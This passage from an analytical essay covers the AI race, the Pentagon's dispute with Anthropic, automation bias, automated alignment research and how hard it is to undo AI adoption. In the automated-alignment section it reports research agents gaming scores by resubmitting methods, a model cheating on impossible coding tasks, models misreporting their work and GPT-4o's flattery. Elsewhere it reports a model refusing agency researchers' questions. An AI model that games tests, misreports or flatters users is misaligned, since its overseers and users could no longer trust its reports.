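The American government now describes AI in similar terms. Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July under the heading "Winning the Race", compares competition in AI to the space race. It proposes cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting American AI to allies. But it also calls for the government to test the most capable models for national security risks.

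The aim of staying ahead is older than this administration. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 also aimed to keep the United States in the lead, though it limited some military and intelligence uses of AI. China announced in 2017 that it intended to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. In Armstrong's terms, this is an instruction to lower s, the level of safety precautions. The strategy also aimed to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days of release and required contracts to allow any lawful use.

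### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic would not accept that last condition. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and insisted that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Michael describes the limits more broadly, as ruling out battle management and weapons development, and he objects that most of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons. Officials also feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Many people would say that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful weapons a country uses.

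The talks collapsed in the winter, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to keep the company's products out of its contracts. Officials normally apply this label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

Hegseth used two laws to make separate designations, and two courts reached different results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found it invalid under the statute and ruled that it unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The law behind that designation covers risks from "any person"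 rather than an adversary, and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms.

Anthropic therefore remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court does not seem to have ruled on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored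 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The refusal changed the military's suppliers more than the AI available to it. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the break, and said it had kept similar limits. Similarly, after employees protested in 2018, Google gave up its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The appeals court's ruling could add to the pressure on companies to drop their limits, because National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

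But Anthropic could afford to refuse. The $200 million ceiling equals about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company sold a record amount of shares two months after losing its appeal. Military spending is also small compared with commercial spending. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, less than 2% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on buildings and equipment that year. If military rivalry ended but the other motives remained, companies would still build AI for their customers, but governments would lose their main argument against slowing those companies down together.

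### Why armed forces seldom give a capability back

Commanders who use AI in war can see what they would lose without it. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers have added software that steers a drone over the last stretch by itself. Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this software could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, hitting ten targets takes 50 to 100 drones without the software and about 13 or 14 with it, an advantage Ukrainian commanders are unlikely to give up while Russia keeps it.

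Israel has used software to suggest targets in Gaza, and the American military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. By 20 November, Michael said, the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives the Pentagon's deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic as 30 September, nearly seven months after Hegseth's decision. An army can therefore remove one company's model, though not quickly, but giving up the capability altogether is harder.

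Secrecy protects military AI programmes from criticism. Voters cannot demand an end to a system they have never heard of, and officials can classify its failures. Outsiders may lack the data to show that a system does more harm than good.

Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight, then adapts to the new speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. If one side picks targets in minutes, the other cannot safely return to a staff process that takes hours. Officers who train only with the software may also lose the ability to work without it.

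Procurement adds ordinary switching costs. In August 2025 the US Army merged 75 software and data contracts into one agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army doesn't have to spend the full amount, but each unit that stores its data and trains its staff on one system makes that system harder to replace.

The hardest obstacle is that a country cannot see whether its rival is holding back. Satellite images can reveal how many missile silos a country has, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for approval. A country that holds back therefore takes on the full military disadvantage but gains little trust, unless the two sides can agree on a way to verify restraint.

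### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. They announced its form during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

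Public reports do not seem to establish that officials held a separate meeting for that exchange. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a dialogue there in which the two sides would share testing methods and set up the incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI on 19 November, and their governments may count that as the exchange.

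The summit produced one new commitment of a sort. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching a system on. In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

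The incident channel also needs much more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. The agreements don't limit how fast either country develops AI, but they could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which would be worthwhile even if the race continues.

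### Whether falling behind is the greater danger

Many people accept that racing is dangerous but think losing would be worse. A state with far better AI might break into its rivals' networks at will, or threaten them with weapons they could not stop. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs a healthy lead over China, partly so that it can give up some of that lead to work on safety. Armstrong's model partly supports this argument. When teams know one another's capabilities and e is 1, the risk of disaster falls from 80% when the leader is ahead by 0.2 to 20% when it is ahead by 0.8.

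This works only if racing widens the gap and the leader then slows down. McGuire says China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that has said its goal is dominance may also use any extra lead to go even faster.

Fear of a shared catastrophe may not restrain anyone either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. In a simplified case, a launch by either side carries a 10% chance of ruining both, and the rival is certain to launch. A country then faces the same 10% risk whatever it does, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice, and launching first at least wins it the prize.

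Restraint can be the better choice for a country if it makes the rival less likely to race, or if a second racer adds to the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that the gains from winning may be smaller than they seem. Suppose a country values racing alone at 4, both sides holding back at 3, both racing at 2 and holding back alone at 1. If the rival's choice is fixed, racing is always better. But if racing raises the chance that the rival races by more than 50 percentage points, say from 30% to 90%, holding back is better. The order of these values matters more than the exact numbers. If both sides racing is so dangerous that it is worse than losing, a country should hold back even when it is sure its rival will race.

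The disagreement is therefore largely about how rivals would respond to restraint, and the evidence on that is poor. Sakharov's testimony suggests that Stalin would not have responded at all. China's leaders today have far closer economic ties with the United States than Stalin did. They also say publicly that AI must remain under human control, but this doesn't show that they would give up a military advantage to keep it there.

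Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists. When politicians describe AI as a contest that one country must win, they make cooperation look naive and caution look like surrender. Rival countries hear the same speeches and prepare to compete. In terms of Armstrong's model, such talk raises e, which people can change, whereas μ depends mostly on the technology. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend describing AI instead as something countries could develop together for shared benefit.

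Their warning is hard to test, because real rivalry also produces talk of races. The export controls, the military budgets and China's own plans would not disappear if American officials chose different words. But governments have also raced against a rival whose strength they had largely imagined. In 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961 analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, but the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

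## Judging the effect of uncritical faith in AI

People can trust AI too much in two ways. One is to believe that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, or that it will solve the problems it causes. The other is to accept an AI system's answers without checking them. These don't always go together, since an engineer can use AI-written code without reading it and still believe that superintelligence will never be built.

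### The belief that AI is inevitable

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of accelerating progress, based on how quickly coal output doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat him as a forerunner of people who now think AI is certain to transform society.

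The best-known modern version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He accepts that any single technology eventually stops improving, but argues that a steeper successor always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that everything under competitive pressure eventually levels off. The evidence can't easily settle this, because exponential growth and growth that levels off look almost the same at first. Something that starts at 1 and doubles each period reaches 32 after five periods, or 31 if it is heading for a ceiling of 1,000. After ten periods the figures are 1,024 and 506. Modis has also had trouble predicting ceilings. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72%, and in the United States it is now about 92%.

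Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who calls transformative AI certain must be certain that machines can be intelligent, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. They think such certainty is closer to faith than to science, though they don't dismiss the weaker claim that transformation is likely. AI has improved quickly since they wrote, and some of the doubts they report, such as the fear that models trained on AI-written text will deteriorate, look less serious now. But even a perfect forecast of what companies will do without intervention wouldn't show that intervention must fail.

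Believing that AGI is inevitable can also make it so. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. For example, suppose it costs a company 10 to join a race to AGI, and the company loses 30 if a rival gets there while it stays out. Joining is worthwhile if the company thinks the chance of a rival succeeding is above one in three. If every company puts that chance at 50%, they all join, and AGI probably arrives. With the same technology and costs, none would join if every company put the chance at 20%, and AGI would not arrive.

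However, belief can't make an impossible machine work, and it doesn't always affect a company's decision. A company that would earn 15 by building AGI alone would join even if it were sure that nobody else would. Belief matters most when profit and rivalry leave the decision close.

Governments have also presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach found this in 2022 in AI policy documents from all four countries they studied: China, the United States, France and Germany. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that Bareis and Katzenbach saw a lock-in effect in this, because investments must bring returns and promises must be kept. The 2025 paper itself argues that people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and critics of its present harms all treat its course as fixed. It examines one text from each group, but two of the three fit the argument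 poorly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction, wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, which suggests it thinks AI's course can be changed.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, told the Carnegie Council that policymakers treat AI like the weather, something they can prepare for but not change, even though people build it and could choose not to. She is right about humanity as a whole, but a small country has much less choice because it can't stop others from building AI.

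If everyone stopped believing that AGI is inevitable but kept their other motives, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers and the Pentagon would still fear China. The belief probably has more effect on people outside the race, who might have tried to regulate or refuse AI but see no point in trying.

### Trusting AI to repair AI

Dignum also describes a documentary clip in which Sam Altman says he tells investors that OpenAI will build a powerful AI and then ask it how to earn them a return. AI companies have a similar hope for safety, where they want AI to take over more and more of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

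In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this plan with Anthropic's models. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix one known failure at a time, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, in a small open model. The agents proposed training methods, ran each for about half an hour on one chip and checked its score on three to five public tests. A separate program also ran a hidden test that the agents knew nothing about. For all ten failures, the model trained with the agents' top method scored better on the hidden test than the untrained model. The gains also held on larger models and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

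Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher working the full eight hours allowed would cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck.

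In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

These results are a good reason to trust AI with failures that people have already identified and can measure, provided the agents can't see the final test. Even then, one test is not enough, because when the agents worked to improve a single score, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They may have missed other cases, because the agents, the model that approved their code and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8 and may have shared the same blind spots.

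Deciding whether a new, more capable model is safe overall is much harder. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI could get this badly wrong without intending to deceive. No test settles the question, and nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Developers would have to train research agents on human approval, which removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Today's models already misreport their work at times. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks.

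They also worry that AI-written studies will tend to make the same mistakes. If there is a 5% chance that ten studies share an assumption that hides a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%, and a laboratory that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident.

Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that people can't easily check. The two papers are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that there is some reason to trust AI to fix known faults but very little to trust it to judge its successors. A company that speeds up development now because it expects AI to judge later systems is relying on a safeguard that nobody has tested.

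### Accepting answers unchecked

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check a person's. Elgin's use of chatbots as evidence about the next fifty years is one example. Experimenters can measure the bias by giving people deliberately bad advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases each, with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. Half saw the advice as the model wrote it, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors who saw the original advice scored about 85%, and those who saw the advice with errors scored about 73%.

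So the course didn't protect the doctors from bad advice. The trial can't show whether they would have done better without AI, since both groups had it. The advice was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a doctor would normally see, and a doctor who saw that many errors at work might soon stop trusting the system.

Experience makes people less likely to be misled by AI errors, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

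People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

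The slowdown may not have lasted. In February 2026 METR reported on a larger trial with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR regards these figures as unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where it helped most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger. The first trial is poor evidence about AI's usefulness today, but it still shows that people's impression of the benefit can be badly wrong. In the second trial, METR also had trouble finding programmers who would work without AI even for pay, which suggests that the shift to AI may be hard to reverse.

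The programmers may simply have preferred AI, but doctors in Poland may have become worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 39 more patients. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance was part of the reason.

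Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who took no part in the research, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. One possible cause is workload, since the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, and tired doctors miss more growths. The study also can't show whether the loss was permanent or would have disappeared after a few weeks of practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill this way.

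### How unchecked use takes hold

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies to explain how a whole profession could stop checking. The value to each person of accepting AI's output unchecked is

U = P(n)/C + r × n,

where n is the number of people who do so, P is the quality of the work, C is the effort it takes, and r is what each of the others adds by working the same way. In Arthur's model, more adopters only make a technology more attractive. Here P eventually falls as n rises, because errors spread and people get worse at noticing them.

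Hila gives no figures, so these are invented. A hundred analysts write reports with AI and draw on one another's work. Those who check their reports spend two hours on each and reach a quality of 96, or 48 per hour. Those who don't check spend one hour on each, and their quality starts at 80 but falls by 0.4 for each analyst who stops checking. Everyone also gains 0.1 for each analyst who works the same way.

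| Analysts who don't check | Value of not checking | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 58 |
| 50 | 65 | 53 |
| 100 | 50 | 48 |

Each analyst does better by not checking, whatever the others do, so they all stop. They end up with 50 each, though they would have had 58 if they had all kept checking. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and at this stage an agreement to check would still make them all better off.

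Suppose that after a few years without practice they need three hours to check a report. A lone checker then gets 32 an hour instead of 48. Even if all hundred went back to checking, they would get only 42 each, less than the 50 they have. The break-even point is 2.4 hours. If checking takes longer than that, the agreement that would have helped them makes everyone worse off until they relearn the skill, and they may never be willing to accept that loss. The habit would then be irreversible, even though nothing physically prevents anyone from checking.

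If the quality of unchecked work fell to 30, the value of not checking would fall to 40, and analysts who could still check in two hours would start checking again, but only if they noticed the decline. If they thought the quality was still 60, they would put the value of not checking at 70 and still not check. METR's first trial shows that skilled people can make this kind of error about their own work.

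Hila also describes less gloomy outcomes. Some people care more about accuracy or understanding than about speed, and enough of them may keep checking to maintain standards. Colleagues can agree on when to check, and employers can require records of where a claim came from and penalise people who don't keep them. In the example, a penalty of 22 would be enough to keep everyone checking at the start, but it would have to be about 38 if checking took three hours.

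The model is not based on data. Nobody has measured how quickly quality falls as checking declines, or whether it falls at all in most kinds of work. The model also leaves out improvements in AI itself, which could raise quality faster than unchecked errors lower it. It covers only the quality of work, but some writers also fear that if people across a whole society relied on AI without checking it, they would lose their influence over that society.

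### When models and people learn from each other

People who don't check a chatbot's answers can also later mistake those answers for independent evidence. They write down what the chatbot told them, the next model is trained on what they wrote, and its answers then seem to confirm what they already believed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could make people's beliefs less varied and entrench false ones.

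Suppose people think the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of some false claim, and a model trained on their writing gives the same odds. If they treat the model as an independent source, they multiply the two and get 4 to 1. The next model learns those odds, and people multiply again to get 16 to 1. A third round takes them to 256 to 1. Their confidence has risen from 67% to 99.6%, though nobody has learned anything new about the claim. People who trusted the model less would reach the same confidence more slowly.

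Qiu and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where an AI system and a group of simulated people kept learning from one another. They also looked for signs of it in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a free website between April 2023 and May 2024. The variety of ideas in these conversations dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new versions of its models, and the drops lasted.

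This is consistent with the loop but doesn't establish it. A new version may attract different users or lead the same users to ask for different things. People's messages to a chatbot are also not the same as their beliefs, and a fall in variety doesn't make the remaining beliefs false. Scientists' views became less varied, for example, when they accepted that continents move. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, including some who don't use chatbots, and show that new models had learned from what the users wrote.

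### What refusing AI costs

Avoiding AI wherever mistakes matter can also do harm. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of the 400 patients examined with AI and 46.6% of the 395 examined without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* says that finding more adenomas reduces the risk of later cancer and death, but also notes that studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on how much AI helps.

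Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by 12.5 percentage points when doctors use it, as in Denmark, and that getting used to it lowers their detection by 6 points when they work without it, as in Poland. A hospital then finds more adenomas overall if it uses AI in more than about a third of its colonoscopies. This threshold is very rough because the figures come from different countries and kinds of study. Using AI would also make the hospital more dependent on it. If the hospital uses AI for every patient and its doctors have lost the 6 points, removing AI lowers detection by 18.5 points, more than the 12.5 it gained by adopting AI.

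The sensible aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on AI as much as its record on a particular task justifies. That requires knowing how often it is wrong on that task and what a mistake would cost. Suppose AI makes a serious error in 2% of reports, and a $5 check catches 80% of those errors. The check saves money on average when an error would cost more than 5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8), or about $310. Hila calls this kind of stakes-based checking "selective offloading".

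If AI improves until only 0.2% of reports contain a serious error, that threshold rises to about $3,100, and people can reasonably check much less. But someone who checks 50 reports a day and used to see an error every day now sees one about every two weeks, which makes it difficult to stay alert. Better AI can therefore make people worse at catching the errors that remain, which may include the most expensive ones.

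Other industries have dealt with this problem. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, so that screeners stay alert and managers know how many they miss. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it thought heavy use of autopilots was weakening their skills. A hospital could likewise have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI each month. If the Danish figures hold, some of those patients would leave with adenomas that AI would have found. The hospital would have to decide how much detection to give up to keep its doctors able to work without AI.

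## Working out what can still be undone with today's AI

How hard it is to undo a step in adopting AI depends largely on how many people have to act. One company can switch off a model that runs on computers it controls. Removing the same model from other companies' software or a public service takes more people and time. Once strangers have downloaded a model, probably nobody can get every copy back.

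### Withdrawing a hosted model

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o twice. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Many of them protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers only, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

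In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days around the removal. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai argues that losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most users thought.

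OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time on 13 February, and this time it did not bring the model back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had liked the model's warmth, and that newer models now offered more warmth and customisation. It also said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand, because free users couldn't choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

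The protest delayed the retirement by 190 days. It continued, but OpenAI didn't give way again. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts about the protest from August 2025 to March 2026.

A model's faults can also make it harder to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and it later listed reduced "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. People who rely on a model emotionally are likely to object most when a company withdraws it. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* describes a "social ratchet effect" of this kind, in which habits and attachments keep people from giving up a technology.

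Both times it withdrew GPT-4o, OpenAI had a newer model to offer, and it kept its own copy of GPT-4o, so it could still reverse the decision. A company that withdrew its best model for safety reasons would have only a weaker one to offer and would probably lose many more customers. GPT-4o's retirement is poor evidence that any company would accept that loss.

### Software and workflows built around a model

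When a company retires a model, each business that uses it has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and retrain its staff. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business and education customers until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than other users, to stop using GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job). Large customers can also turn on temporary access to some older models if their workflows depend on them, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These arrangements suggest that changing models usually takes weeks or months. Going back to work without AI would take longer, especially if staff had lost the skills to do it.

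People commonly assume that a technology gets harder to remove as more things depend on it. Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, provides a test of this. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in a programming language called Zig. Programmers using Zig must manage much of the computer's memory themselves, and Bun leaked memory and crashed as a result. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these errors automatically, but by then Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig.

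Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that AI converted all of Bun to Rust in 11 days that May. At peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked on it at once. Some translated the code, and others saw only the result and looked for reasons it was wrong. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the code ran at first, and the agents fixed some 1,600 errors before they could begin testing. The finished version passed all of Bun's existing tests but introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

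The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it by hand, with no time for other improvements, and says the team would never have done that. Since nobody able to make the change would have spent that much time on it, the choice of language was in effect irreversible until AI reduced the labor required.

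If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the manual conversion would have cost $900,000, more than five times as much as the AI conversion. Embedding still raises the cost of switching, because a larger program has more code to convert. But on these figures, a program five times Bun's size would still cost less to convert with AI than Bun would have cost to convert by hand.

This is one case, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the AI he used. There is some outside confirmation that the new version works, since Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it already ran on the Rust version. Bun's tests also gave it an unusual advantage, because they make over a million checks and work on a program in either language. A company without good tests might convert its software just as quickly without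 knowing what it had broken.

AI should also make it easier to leave an AI supplier, since an agent can rewrite a company's instructions for a rival supplier's model and compare the results. It is much less help to a company that wants to stop using AI. Bun's team now maintains about 780,000 lines of Rust, most of which Claude wrote, and uses Claude to find and fix faults in them. If the team gave up AI, it would lose the tool that made the conversion affordable. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* warns that control over the means of producing software matters more as AI produces more of it. So AI seems to make it easier to change languages and suppliers, but harder to do without AI.

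### Laws and public services

A legislature, a government agency or a court can stop a public service from using an automated system. The service recovers faster if the old way of doing the work still exists. Two well-known reversals involved much simpler programs than today's AI but raised the same practical problems.

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school-leaving exams. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades, partly from each school's past results. About 39% of the grades students received on 13 August were lower than their teachers had recommended. Four days later the government abandoned the model and gave each student the higher of the two grades. It could act that fast because schools had already submitted the teachers' grades. Even so, the share of top grades rose from about a quarter to well over a third, and universities had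 to find room for students they had turned away.

Australia took years to undo its "Robodebt" scheme. From 2015 the government automatically compared tax and welfare records to find people it thought it had overpaid. The calculation spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. The scheme could make about 20,000 checks a week, as many as staff had previously made in a year. The government had counted on the recovered money in its budgets. It stopped relying on the calculation only in November 2019, when it was losing a court case. In May 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts worth A$721 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, though the payments could not undo the distress the scheme had caused.

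A law that depends on AI's speed could be even harder to reverse. Suppose a law requires an agency to decide every benefit claim within a day, and the agency uses AI to meet the deadline and cuts its caseworkers from 2,000 to 200. If the AI turns out to be unfair, the legislature can repeal the deadline in a week. But if the agency can train only 300 caseworkers a year, it will need six years to rebuild its staff, and it will probably keep using the AI in the meantime. Keeping 800 caseworkers would cost more every year but would cut the rebuilding time to four years.

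### Published weights

Nobody can switch off a model once its weights are on other people's computers. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published the model WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because the team had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the model and soon put it back online.

Recalling an AI model works only if everyone who has a copy deletes it, because a single copy is enough to make more. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each is 99.9% likely to delete it when asked. On average ten copies will survive, and the chance that none survive is about 1 in 22,000.

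Governments could still make a published model harder to use by ordering websites to remove it and cloud companies not to run it. This would stop many people from using the largest models, which need expensive servers. But these measures would work only for a limited time. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year or less before.

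### What the gap between open and closed models leaves

Open models also limit what a company can achieve by withdrawing a closed one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If a company withdraws its best model on the day of release, the public will therefore get an open model of similar overall ability about four months later. If the company waits four months or more to withdraw it, a comparable open model will usually exist already.

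GPT-4o is an extreme example. Two days before first removing it, OpenAI published an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone could download a more capable model, but the people protesting the removal wanted GPT-4o's particular manner, which OpenAI did withdraw.

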